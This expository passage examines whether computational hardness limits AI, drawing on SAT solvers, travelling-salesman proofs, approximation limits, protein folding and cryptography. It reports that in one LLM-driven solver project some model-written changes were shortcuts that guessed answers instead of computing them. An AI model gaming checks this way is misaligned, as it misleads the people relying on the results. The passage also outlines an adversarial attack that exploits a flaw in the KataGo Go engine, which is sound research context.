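The travelling salesman problem has a similar history. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the most efficient route between 22 cities. The claim assumes the laptop checks every tour, but with the Held–Karp method it would take about two seconds. In 2025, researchers at Waterloo and elsewhere found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 South Korean bars and proved that no reordering could save even one second of its estimated 178 days.

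Their proof used the cutting-plane method, which starts with a relaxed version of the problem. A real tour either uses a link between two stops or doesn't, but the relaxed version allows fractions of a link, as long as the fractions at each stop add up to two, one for arriving and one for leaving. Linear programming solves this quickly, and the answer can't be longer than the shortest real tour, because every real tour also meets the relaxed rules. The researchers then add more rules that all tours obey. For example, the links leading out of any group of stops must total at least two, because the traveller has to enter the group and leave it. Each rule can raise the lower limit on the length of a tour. When new rules stop helping, the program splits the problem into two branches, one that uses a certain link and one that doesn't. A tour is proved optimal once the lower limit in every branch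 is at least as high as the tour's length.

Another program had found the best tour of the Korean bars within days, and the rest of the three months went mostly to proving that no tour was shorter. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* compares the work with that for four other large road tours.

| Tour | Stops | Year | Subproblems after splitting | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
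| US historic sites | 49,603 | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years |
| UK pubs | 49,687 | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years |
| Dutch monuments | 57,912 | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years |
| Japanese shops | 40,426 | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years |
| South Korean bars | 81,998 | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years |

The largest tour needed by far the fewest subproblems. The team had spent more time finding good rules and choosing each split, but wondered whether it had been lucky with this map. The times in the table show no sign of growing exponentially with the number of stops, though five tours solved with changing methods can't establish a growth rate. The overall record is still an 85,900-point tour from chip design at Bell Laboratories, dated 2005/06 in the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*.

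Some maps do defeat the same software, though a courier is unlikely to come across one by accident. In *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, Vercesi and Buchanan (2026) construct maps for which the number of "in and back out" rules needed grows exponentially. With fewer rules, the program returns several separate loops that are shorter in total than any real tour. When the distance from one city to another can differ from the distance back, the number of rules grows at least in proportion to 1.618^n. Some of the maps are points in a plane with ordinary distances, and Concorde, the program behind the tours above, takes exponentially longer on them as they grow.

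### Why real instances are often easier

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the gap between worst cases and real ones. Each covers only part of it.

One explanation is that many real formulas are nearly tree-shaped. A formula's network has a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. The network's treewidth, w, measures how far it is from being a tree, which has a treewidth of 1. If w is small, an algorithm can work through the formula piece by piece, tracking only about w variables at a time, in roughly 2^w × n steps for n variables. With a treewidth of 10, a formula with a million variables takes about a billion steps. The method is useless at a treewidth of 100, yet solvers succeed on many industrial formulas whose treewidth is far too large for it.

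Another explanation is that giving values to a few variables can make the rest of a formula easy to solve. A set of variables with this effect is called a backdoor. In the package example, C alone is a backdoor. Whether C is true or false, every remaining clause has at most two terms, and polynomial-time algorithms exist for formulas of that kind. A solver given a backdoor of k variables has to try at most 2^k combinations of their values. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman, who introduced the idea in 2003, found a backdoor of just 12 variables in a logistics formula with nearly 7,000. But finding a small backdoor can itself be hard, and nobody can quickly tell whether a new formula has one. Backdoors are therefore more useful for explaining a solver's success afterward than for predicting it.

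Smoothed analysis, introduced by Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng in 2001, explains why some worst cases almost never occur. Their example was the simplex method for linear programming. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty had constructed inputs on which it takes exponential time, yet businesses had used it for decades without trouble. Spielman and Teng imagined an opponent who picks the worst possible input x, after which random noise of size σ slightly changes every number in it. The smoothed running time is the largest average that the opponent can force:

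maximum over x of the average running time on (x + noise).

Spielman and Teng (2004) studied the average time the simplex method takes when small random errors, with standard deviation σ, are added to the numbers in a linear program. They proved that, for one version of the method, this average is at most polynomial in the input size and 1/σ, whatever the original program. Inputs that take exponential time must therefore be isolated, so a small error in measuring costs or distances will almost certainly move the input away from them.

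The result helps explain how the record tours were found, since the cutting-plane method solves a huge number of linear programs. It explains why each program can be solved quickly, but not why so few subproblems were enough. Noise in the distances doesn't seem to make the travelling salesman problem easy in general. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking proved that, for a broad class of problems about choosing the best subset, noise makes a problem solvable in polynomial time on average only if some randomised algorithm is already fast whenever the numbers in the input are small. The travelling salesman problem has no such algorithm under standard assumptions, because it is NP-hard even when every distance is 1 or 2. Smoothed analysis is less useful for SAT. A clause either contains a variable or doesn't, so there is no small measurement error to add, and if the clauses of a circuit-checking formula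 were changed at random, the formula would no longer describe the circuit.

### Solvers written by language models

If real formulas are easy to solve because of their structure, a solver designed for one kind of structure should do better than a general one on formulas with that structure. Writing a solver for every source of formulas used to take too much work, but AI has made it practical by greatly reducing that work.

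The first large project of this kind, SATLUTION, improved a general solver. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which was built at the chip company NVIDIA. It started with the code of five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 cycles, one Claude model planned changes and another wrote them, across tens of thousands of lines of code. The system then checked the new solver's answers and proofs, and timed it on the 400 formulas from 2024, which took about an hour on 800 machines.

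An early trial showed that the checks mattered. Without a fixed set of rules for the models, 7 of 20 cycles failed and another 8 made the solver much worse. Some of the changes were shortcuts that guessed whether a formula had a solution instead of working it out.

SATLUTION's best solver was then tested on the formulas from the 2025 competition, which had not been used to develop it. It solved 347, compared with 334 for the official winner on the same machines. That winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, had also been developed with the help of language models, according to Green and colleagues. Solving 13 more formulas is real progress in a mature field, but largely the same formulas remain hard.

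Specialised solvers have made much larger gains. Green and colleagues took 189 families of formulas, each from a single source, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write new solvers for each family. They gave the model 80% of the formulas and measured the solvers' speed on the rest. On average, a solver cost $37 and took an hour and a half to produce. They compared the new solvers with whichever of four recent competition winners did best on each family. On a score that penalises unsolved formulas, the new solvers were 12 times better on average, or 5 times better when the time to check their answers was included. In 14% of families, they were at least 100 times better even with checking.

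Most of this came from recovering structure that the translation into clauses had hidden. One family of problems amounts to deciding whether a certain number of rooks fit on a chessboard without attacking one another. The specialist solver detects the board and counts its rows. Clause learning can't use this kind of counting argument on the pigeonhole problem. The specialist solvers contained no new algorithms. The model chose suitable methods from decades of published research and combined them.

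The specialists also depend heavily on the structure of their own formula families, and most quickly stop without an answer on formulas from others. One was 10,000 times worse than the general solvers because its test set included a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, unlike any in its training set. On 68 of the 189 families, the specialists did no better than the best general solver. The researchers also put specialists into five real engineering systems, but the specialists beat the existing tools on new tasks in only two, partly because some of those tools skip proofs or don't use SAT. A general solver assembled from more than a hundred early specialists did win the 2026 competition's SAT track, but a different solver won the main track overall.

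By November 2026, a model could write a program for a single instance. Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, selected ten open problems from MIPLIB, a library of planning problems on which commercial software had failed for years to find or prove the best answer. One GPT-6.2 Astra agent worked on each problem, with instructions to design an algorithm for it. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) reports the first five tests:

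| Problem | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| assign1-10-4 | Proved the best answer | 11 minutes |
| bppc6-06 | Proved the best answer | 20 minutes |
| bab3 | Proved the best answer | 34 minutes |
| momentum3 | Better answer and tighter limit | 150 minutes |
| comp12-2idx | No improvement | 150 minutes |

The problem bab3 concerns routes for teams of workers and has 393,800 variables. In 2019, commercial software found the best answer to bppc6-06, a packing problem, after about 11 hours on 48 processor threads, but could not prove it was the best.

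Rybin chose the problems, and a few of those tested across several libraries already had solutions in the literature, so the results can't show what share of all open problems could be solved this way. According to Radar Digital, MIPLIB still listed the three problems with new proofs as open in late November, and nobody had independently confirmed the proofs. If the proofs are correct, some practical instances that had looked intractable for years were only too hard for general-purpose software. Astra's programs would also save time on problems of the sizes people use, unlike the algorithm that refuted ETH.

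### Random formulas and the threshold near 4.27

Random formulas have much less structure. Each clause of a random 3-SAT formula contains three variables chosen at random, each negated with probability one half. The ratio r of clauses to variables matters most. When r is below about 4.27, nearly all large formulas have a solution, and when it is above, nearly all have none.

A simple calculation shows why there has to be a threshold. Each clause rules out one-eighth of all assignments, so a formula with n variables and rn clauses has on average

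2^n × (7/8)^(rn)

solutions. This average shrinks towards zero once r exceeds 5.19, so most large formulas beyond that point have no solution. The actual threshold is lower because solutions come in clusters. At r = 4.27, a formula with 100 variables has about 220,000 solutions on average, but a large share of such formulas have none, and a few have an enormous number.

The hardest random formulas of a given size are close to the threshold. With few clauses, almost any sequence of guesses can be extended to a solution, and with many, wrong guesses quickly lead to conflicts. Near 4.27 clauses per variable, a solver can make many wrong guesses before reaching a conflict. Proving that there is no solution becomes impractical at several hundred variables. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random formulas above the threshold almost always need exponentially long proofs by resolution,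 so clause learning can't avoid taking exponential time on them.

A benchmark called frb100-40 shows how long a small random problem can go unsolved. It has 100 variables, each with 40 possible values. Its creator, Xu, built it around a hidden solution, using a method that places it near a similar threshold. In 2005 Xu predicted that nobody would solve it on a PC within a day for at least 20 years. *Unweighted Stochastic Local Search can be Effective for Random CSP Benchmarks*, from 2014, quotes the prediction and reports a program that could satisfy 99 of the variables in about 29 hours. Uğurlu (2026), in *frb100-40 After Two Decades*, gave a solution for all 100. Finding a solution is still hard, although checking one is quick. In a planned comparison, Uğurlu ran each of three search programs 56 times, and none of them found a full solution.

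Premise 3 is plausible for random formulas near the threshold, at least with known methods. The threshold is of little use for predicting how hard industrial formulas are, because their clauses are not random. A formula that describes a circuit and a randomly generated one can differ enormously in difficulty even when they have the same ratio of clauses to variables.

### Average-case complexity and the five worlds

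Average-case complexity theory studies how hard problems are on typical inputs. It uses a probability distribution to describe how likely each input is to come up. The average running time can be misleading. If one input in 2^n takes 4^n steps and all the others take n^2, the average is about 2^n, even though the slow input almost never comes up. Under one common definition, a problem is therefore easy on average if an algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in n and 1/δ while failing on at most a small share δ of inputs.

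In a 1995 essay, Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in which hard problems exist. He illustrated them with a teacher who wants to embarrass the young mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting him problems he can't solve.

| World | What the teacher can do | Premise 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Nothing: P = NP, or something close to it, so Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher can check | Irrelevant, since premise 2 fails |
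| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it | False |
| Pessiland | Produce hard problems quickly, but without knowing the answers | True for some sources of problems |
| Minicrypt | Produce hard problems together with their answers | True for some sources of problems |
| Cryptomania | Also share secrets with the other pupils by speaking openly in front of Gauss | True for some sources of problems |

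Nobody has proved which world is the real one. Heuristica requires every problem in NP to be easy on average for every distribution that an efficient program can sample from, so the success of SAT solvers does not show that we live there. Random formulas near the threshold seem to be a counterexample, and so does frb100-40, whose creator produced a hard problem together with its answer, as in Minicrypt. Most cryptographers believe that the real world is Cryptomania, and modern encryption depends on problems made hard on purpose.

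Heuristica would make premise 3 false for practically every task, as long as an efficient program can imitate whatever produces the instances. Even then, "easy" would only mean polynomial time, with no limit on the constant factor. None of the five worlds would make premise 3 true for every task. Pessiland, Minicrypt and Cryptomania guarantee only that some source produces hard instances, and that source might be a contrived program that no courier or chip designer would run. Applying premise 3 to deliveries or circuits still requires collecting real instances, running the best available solvers on them, and measuring how the running time grows.

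## Exact answers and good-enough answers

When no method can find the best answer to a problem in a reasonable time, a computer may still quickly find one that is nearly as good. Premise 4 of the argument, that only the best answer is acceptable, is false for most of the examples people give, from delivery routes to board games. But for some problems, theorists have proved that getting close to the best answer is as hard as finding it, and for some tasks a nearly correct answer is useless.

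### Approximation ratios

An approximation ratio is a guarantee of how close an algorithm's answers are to the best possible one. If a method never returns a tour more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest one, it has a ratio of 1.5. When the goal is to maximize a value, as in loading a van with the most valuable goods, the ratio is below 1, and a method with a ratio of 0.9 always achieves at least 90% of the best possible value. The guarantee covers every input, so it describes the worst case.

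The best-known example concerns tours whose distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that going straight from one stop to another is never longer than going through a third. Road distances obey it, but air fares often don't. In 1976, Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a polynomial-time method that always produces a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

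Suppose a courier has five stops. A, B and C lie on a straight line, with 11 km between neighbours. D and E lie to one side, 11 km apart. D is 10 km from both A and B, and E is 10 km from both B and C. The method has three steps:

1. **Connect the stops.** Find the shortest set of links that joins all the stops together, which a computer can do quickly. Here it is the zigzag A–D–B–E–C, with a length of 40 km.
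2. **Pair the odd ones.** The number of stops with an odd number of links is always even. Join these stops in pairs, adding as little distance as possible. Here only A and C have an odd number of links, so the method adds the 22 km link between them.
3. **Go round.** Every stop now has an even number of links, so the courier can travel along each link exactly once and end up back at the start. If this route passes a stop twice, the courier skips the second visit, which never adds distance. Here nothing repeats, and the tour is 62 km long.

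The shortest tour, A–B–C–E–D–A, is 53 km, so the method's answer is 17% too long. It can never be more than 50% too long. Removing one link from the shortest tour leaves a set of links that still joins all the stops, so the links in step 1 can't be longer in total than that tour. The limit for step 2 comes from a round trip that visits only the odd stops, in the same order as the shortest tour. This trip is no longer than the tour, and its alternate links give two ways to pair the odd stops, so the shorter way is at most half as long as the tour.

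A simpler method skips the pairing and travels every link from step 1 twice, taking shortcuts past repeated stops. Its ratio is 2, as Azarmehr and Behnezhad explain in *Metric TSP in Sublinear Time* (2026). Their algorithm estimates the length of the shortest tour to within a fixed factor below 2, but it doesn't produce a tour. When there are many stops, it looks up only a small share of the distances.

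Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) recall in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* that some people thought 1.5 was the best possible ratio, partly because it is a neat number. In 2020, Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered the ratio by about 10^-36. Later work increased the reduction to about 10^-34, according to *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026). Klein guesses that the true limit is 4/3. So far, theorists have proved only that a ratio below 123/122 is NP-hard to achieve, so a polynomial-time method that always comes within 1% of the shortest tour could still exist.

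Programs usually do far better than these guarantees. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that by 2007 was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, or less than 50 metres too long for every 100 km. Researchers can measure the gap without knowing the shortest tour, because relaxed versions of the problem give a lower limit on its length.

Without the triangle inequality, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within any fixed ratio of the cheapest unless P = NP. The proof uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits each of its n points once. Each link in the network gets a fare of 1, and each missing link gets a fare of 1,000n. If the round trip exists, the cheapest tour costs n. Otherwise, every tour costs more than 1,000n. A method that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the cheapest fare would therefore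 show whether the round trip exists.

### The PCP theorem

In the early 1990s, theorists proved that many problems have limits of this kind even without such extreme numbers. They relied mainly on the PCP theorem, where PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proofs".

Someone who checks a proposed solution to a SAT formula normally has to read all of it, because one wrong value may break only one clause. By the PCP theorem, solutions can be written in a longer format, still polynomial in length, for which spot checks are enough. For each spot check, the checker reads a fixed number of bits at random places, however long the text is. A correct solution in this format always passes. If the formula has no solution, any text fails at least half of the possible spot checks, so its chance of passing twenty independent checks is less than one in a million.

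This turns a question about exact answers into one about approximate ones. The new problem is to find a text that passes as many of the possible spot checks as it can. If the formula has a solution, some text passes them all, and if it doesn't, no text passes more than half. An algorithm that always found a text passing at least, say, 60% of the maximum number of checks would distinguish the two cases and so solve SAT.

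Each spot check can be written as a few clauses, so the same reasoning applies to MAX SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a formula as possible. *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT* (Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits proved so far. The PCP theorem implies only that some fixed ratio below 1 cannot be guaranteed in polynomial time unless P = NP. Johan Håstad found the exact limit when every clause has three terms. A random assignment satisfies each such clause with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations of values fails to satisfy it. Håstad proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio above 7/8 unless P = NP, even on formulas where some assignment satisfies every clause.

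### The unique games theorem

For many other problems, there was a gap between the best known guarantee and the proven limit. In 2002, Subhash Khot proposed the unique games conjecture, which would close many of these gaps. *On the Proof of the 2-to-2 Games Conjecture* (Khot, 2019) outlines the proof of a weaker version. *Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved the full conjecture in a collection of 722 manuscripts released in October 2026, and that the proof has been formalised in Lean.

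In a unique game, each point of a network needs a label, such as a digit from 0 to 9. Each link has a rule, such as "add 3, and start again from 0 after 9", under which the label at one end determines the label at the other. If some labelling obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each label at a single point and following the links. The problem gets harder when a few rules have to be broken, because a mistake in choosing which ones can lead to wrong labels throughout the network.

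The theorem applies to any small positive numbers ε and δ. Given enough labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some labelling satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from games in which no labelling satisfies more than a fraction δ. If both numbers are 0.01, an algorithm would have to tell games in which 99% of the rules can be satisfied together from games in which at most 1% can.

The best-known consequence concerns Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a method that works as follows:

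1. Place the points on a sphere, in as many dimensions as necessary, so that linked points are as far apart as possible. A link whose ends are at an angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2, and a computer can find a placement whose total score is as high as possible, to any required precision.
2. Slice the sphere in half through its centre in a random direction. The two halves are the groups. A link's ends land in different halves with probability θ/180°.

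The total score in step 1 is at least the number of links in the best cut, because placing the two groups at opposite poles gives that number. The probability of cutting a link in step 2 is at least about 0.878 times the link's score, and this ratio is lowest at an angle of about 134°. On average, the method therefore cuts at least 87.8% as many links as the best cut. For five points in a ring, neighbours end up 144° apart, so each link has an 80% chance of being cut. The method then cuts four of the five links on average, which is the most any cut can achieve.

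No polynomial-time method can improve on the guarantee of 0.878 unless P = NP. This follows from the unique games theorem, and OpenAI also proved it directly, according to the abstracts in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). A second direct proof concerns vertex cover, which is the problem a city faces if it wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible so that every street has a camera at one or both ends. A simple method repeatedly picks a street without a camera and puts one at each end, and it never uses more than twice the minimum number. The proof shows that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed ratio below 2 unless P = NP.

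The table shows how much these limits vary. All six problems are NP-hard.

| Problem | Best known guarantee | Proven limit unless P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| Most valuable load within a weight limit | Any share below 100% of the best | 100% |
| Shortest tour with the triangle inequality | Just under 1.5 times the shortest | 123/122 times |
| Fewest cameras to cover every street | 2 times the fewest | 2 times |
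| Max-Cut | 87.8% of the best | 87.8% |
| Satisfying clauses with exactly three terms | 87.5% of the best | 87.5% |
| Largest group of mutual friends among n people | A share that shrinks almost as fast as 1/n | A share of 1/n^0.99 |

For the last problem, approximation offers almost no way around premise 4 if we require a guarantee on the quality of the answer. Problems in the same complexity class can therefore range from those with excellent approximations to those with no useful ones.

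These limits also concern worst cases. An algorithm could find 99% of the best cut on every network anyone has ever drawn without contradicting them. Polynomial-time algorithms find the exact best cut on any network that can be drawn without crossing lines. Unique games are also easy on expanders, which are networks where every group of up to half the points has many links to the rest. *unique games a three act play* (2010) presents one such result, by Konstantin and Yury Makarychev. The limits are also asymptotic. OpenAI's proof translates 3-SAT formulas into unique games in polynomial time for any fixed ε and δ. But a polynomial can have a huge exponent or constant factor, so the theorem by itself doesn't show that games of any particular size are hard.

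### Game engines and solved games

Solving a game means proving what the result will be under perfect play. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues began the computation to solve checkers in 1989 and finished in 2007, proving that perfect play leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, chess about 10^45, and Go about 2 × 10^170. Nobody has solved chess or Go on a full-size board. For chess, existing tables give the result under perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, but a game starts with 32.

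Programs became far better than humans at both games without coming close to a solution. AlphaZero uses a neural network to estimate which moves in a position are promising and how likely each side is to win. Its search then follows mainly the promising moves. In a 1,000-game chess match reported in 2018, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and its opponent, Stockfish, about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Its estimates were often slightly wrong, but it only had to choose better moves than its opponent.

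An exact solution still has an advantage over a good-enough one when an adversary can search for the worst case. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go engine. The attacker won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, though it was otherwise weak enough for human amateurs to beat. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick and beat a top engine in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer. Ordinary opponents had never exposed the flaw, which an engine that had solved Go would not have.

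### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The claim that protein folding is NP-hard refers to simplified models of folding.

The most studied simplified model of protein folding is the HP model, which Ken Dill introduced in 1985. It represents a protein as a string of beads on a grid. Each bead is either H, which avoids water, or P, which doesn't. The best fold puts the most pairs of H beads next to each other, not counting neighbours on the string. The string H-P-P-H has no such pair when it is straight, but has one when it is folded into a square. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a cubic grid is NP-hard.

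AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, solves a different problem.

| | HP model | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Any string of beads | Mostly proteins that occur in nature |
| Information available | The string | The chain, related chains from other species, and patterns learned from well over 100,000 known structures |
| Goal | The fold with the most contacts | A shape close to the one experiments find |

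If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so pairs that change together across related chains from different species are probably close to each other. In a 2020 blind test of structure prediction, AlphaFold 2 placed the backbone of a typical protein to within about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. The next-best method's error was nearly three times as large.

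Natural proteins are also unlikely to be worst cases. A chain with 100 joints that can each take three positions has about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes, yet many proteins fold in under a second. Molecules can't solve NP-hard problems by any special means, so if a chain's lowest-energy shape were too hard to find, the molecule would probably get stuck in another shape, which is the one a biologist would want to predict. Cells depend on proteins that fold reliably, so evolution has tended to remove chains that don't.

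AlphaFold 2's failures fit this explanation better than they fit the hardness theorem. It does much worse on proteins with few known relatives, where it lacks the evolutionary clues. Some proteins switch between two folds, and when Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold 2 on these in 2022, 94% of its predictions matched one fold but not the other. It had too little information about these proteins, and nothing suggests that it ran into exponential search.

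### Molecular simulation

Chemists want to use the laws of quantum mechanics to calculate how molecules behave. An exact calculation has to consider every way of distributing the electrons among the available orbitals, the regions they can occupy. For 18 electrons in 18 orbitals, with the electrons split evenly between two spin states, there are about 2.4 billion ways. For 36 electrons in 36 orbitals, there are about 8 × 10^19.

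Approximate methods avoid this exponential growth. Density functional theory works with the density of electrons at each point in space instead of tracking all their joint arrangements, and the computing it needs typically grows as the cube of the molecule's size. A more accurate method, CCSD(T), starts from the most important arrangement and adds corrections for small groups of electrons. The computing it needs grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as much.

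In a blind test published in 2020, Janus Eriksen and colleagues compared estimates of benzene's energy that research groups had made with several of the best approximate methods. The test modelled the molecule as 30 electrons in 108 orbitals, which allows about 8 × 10^35 arrangements. Most of the estimates were close together, with a typical spread of 0.8 kilocalories per mole. Chemists usually aim for an error below 1. The researchers still considered the spread large, because the same methods agree much better on smaller molecules.

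Chemistry depends on small differences between large energies, so its calculations need far more precision than delivery routes do. An error of 1 kilocalorie per mole is less than 0.001% of benzene's total energy, but at room temperature an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed about fivefold. An approximation ratio would therefore be a poor way to judge these methods, since an answer within 1% of the total energy would be useless.

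The standard methods fail in some well-understood situations, and a molecule's size doesn't predict whether they will fail. CCSD(T) breaks down when the two atoms of a nitrogen molecule are pulled apart, because many arrangements of the electrons become equally important. Common versions of density functional theory make large errors for a single electron shared between two distant protons, a problem that students can solve exactly. The chromium dimer has just two atoms, but researchers struggled for decades to calculate it accurately, until Henrik Larsson and colleagues published a detailed solution in 2022. Similar difficulties occur in the metal clusters of some enzymes and in certain superconductors.

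Some systems probably need exponential time in the worst case. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a proof that a problem about the energy of electrically charged particles is QMA-hard. QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP, so even quantum computers probably can't solve every case efficiently. But the molecules chemists study may not be worst cases. In 2023, Seunghoon Lee, Garnet Chan and colleagues looked for evidence that quantum computers would have an exponential advantage in finding the lowest energies of typical molecules. They concluded that such evidence had not yet been found, partly because the computation needed for good classical approximations didn't appear to grow exponentially on the systems they studied. Premise 4 therefore looks false for most of chemistry, though today's approximations aren't good enough for some valuable problems.

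### What the last few per cent is worth

The everyday examples in the debate, such as packing a suitcase or drawing up a schedule, are mostly problems with good approximations. Suppose an office has two printers and five jobs, which take 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours. A simple rule assigns the longest remaining job to whichever printer will be free first. With this rule the printers finish after 7 hours, but the shortest possible time is 6. Ronald Graham proved in 1969 that with two machines the rule never takes more than 7/6 of the shortest possible time, a limit this example reaches.

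Packing by weight is easier still. To choose the most valuable load for a van, a program can round the values slightly and solve the rounded problem exactly. For 50 items and a loss of at most 1%, this takes about 12 million steps, while trying every combination would take 10^15. To fit parcels into as few vans as possible, a program can place them from largest to smallest, each in the first van with room. When 90 vans would be enough, this method never uses more than 110, and it usually uses far fewer.

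Gwern points out that a shipping company can gain a major advantage from the last 1–2% of efficiency. This doesn't support premise 4, because a company that gets within 0.05% of the best plan already has nearly all of that gain. UPS has estimated that its route-planning software, ORION, saves about 100 million miles a year, or six to eight miles per driver per day. UPS got these savings by replacing decent routes with better ones, and it didn't need to prove that any route was the best.

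Getting from a good answer to an exact one often takes a lot of computation and improves the result only slightly. For the tour of South Korean bars, most of the work went into proving that a route found within days was the best. Inaccurate data also make an exact answer less useful. If a courier's estimates of travel times are off by 5%, the route that is optimal on paper may not be optimal on the road, and cutting a final 0.1% from the planned time has no practical value.

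Real plans also contain rules that can't be broken even slightly. An exam timetable must not put a student in two rooms at once, and a nurse can't work two shifts at the same time. When every delivery has a fixed time slot, just finding a route that meets all of them is NP-hard, so a planner may have no valid route to improve on. Premise 4 holds only if nobody can change the rules, but planners usually respond by relaxing one. A company might accept a few late deliveries and pay compensation, or hire another driver.

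### Tasks where a near miss is worthless

An engineer who uses a SAT solver to look for a bug in a chip wants an input that makes the chip give a wrong answer. An assignment that satisfies all but one of a million clauses may describe a chip that breaks the wiring rules at one point, so it doesn't show whether the real chip has a bug. Likewise, a colouring meant to improve the lower bound on a Ramsey number proves nothing if one forbidden group remains, and a secret key with one wrong digit doesn't decrypt the message.

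In each of these tasks, a candidate solution either passes or fails, and one that almost passes is no more useful than one that fails badly, even if it satisfies more clauses or has more correct digits.

A near miss can still help in the search for an exact answer. OpenAI's Codex improved the bound on R(8,10) by repairing a colouring that at first broke the rules. But on the frb100-40 benchmark, progress from near misses stalled for more than a decade with 99 of the 100 variables satisfied. Premise 4 best fits tasks where a near miss is useless in practice and gives no hint about where the exact answer lies.

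## Cryptography as a test of hardness against AI

Most everyday tasks fail at least one premise of the argument that hard problems limit AI. Cryptographers, however, choose their own problems, and they try to choose ones for which the first four premises hold:

- **Size:** they make the secret key long enough to put a search for it out of reach, with a safety margin.
- **Growth:** each extra bit of key is meant to double the attacker's work.
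- **Typicality:** a computer picks the key at random, and in a good design a typical key is about as hard to find as any other.
- **Exactness:** a key that is almost right decrypts nothing.

Ciphers are therefore a good test of whether greater intelligence can get around hardness that people have created on purpose.

### A 128-bit key as a concrete problem

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used cipher in which sender and receiver share one secret key. In AES-128, the version with the shortest key, the key is a string of 128 ones and zeros that controls how the cipher scrambles text over ten rounds. An attacker may intercept some scrambled text and know part of the original, such as a header that a bank puts at the start of every message. The attacker can then test a key by scrambling the header with it and checking whether the result matches the intercepted text.

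A 128-bit key has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. Changing one bit of the key changes about half the bits of the scrambled text, so a wrong guess doesn't reveal how many of its bits were right. The table gives the time needed to try every key on a machine that tests 10^18 keys a second. This is faster than the machine in the earlier tables could manage, because that machine performs only 10^18 steps a second and testing one key takes many steps.

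| Key length in bits | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 56 | less than a tenth of a second |
| 80 | 14 days |
| 128 | 11 trillion years |
| 256 | about 4 × 10^51 years |

The 56-bit key is the one used by DES, the American standard before AES. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. Against a 128-bit key, even a billion of the machines in the table would need about 11,000 years. In the earlier password-guessing example, the limit was 65 bits in 2026. If it keeps growing by one bit every two years, it will reach 128 bits in 2152.

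A large quantum computer could find a 128-bit key in roughly 2^64 steps, using a method that Lov Grover published in 1996. At a billion steps a second, one machine would take around 500 years. Sharing the work among many machines helps much less than it would with ordinary computers, because most of the steps have to follow one another. Users who want a larger safety margin can choose 256-bit keys.

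RSA, an older system for encryption and digital signatures, needs much longer keys because attackers have something better than exhaustive search. An RSA key includes a public number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor N can work out the rest. The best published method for large N on ordinary computers, the number field sieve, takes roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

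steps. This grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits, but slower than any exponential. When N has 2,048 bits, a common size, it takes about 40 extra bits to double the work. Elliptic-curve systems, a more compact alternative, typically use 256-bit keys. The best published attack on a well-chosen curve takes about the square root of the number of keys, so these systems offer about as much protection as AES-128.

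### Why ciphers have no proof of security

The figure of 11 trillion years is the cost of one method, and nobody has proved that AES has no faster one. The same is true of RSA and every other cipher in everyday use. (The one-time pad is provably unbreakable, but it needs a random key as long as all the messages it will ever encrypt.)

Anyone can check a proposed key quickly, so a proof that finding keys takes more than polynomial time as they get longer would also prove P ≠ NP. Even that proof would not show that AES-128 is hard to break, because its key has a fixed length. Mathematicians would have to prove that every method of finding a 128-bit key takes an enormous number of steps, and they have no techniques that come close to doing this for a practical cipher.

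Basing a cipher on an NP-hard problem doesn't solve this, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case and a cipher needs typical keys to be hard to find. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on Subset Sum, which is NP-complete. A small example shows how it worked:

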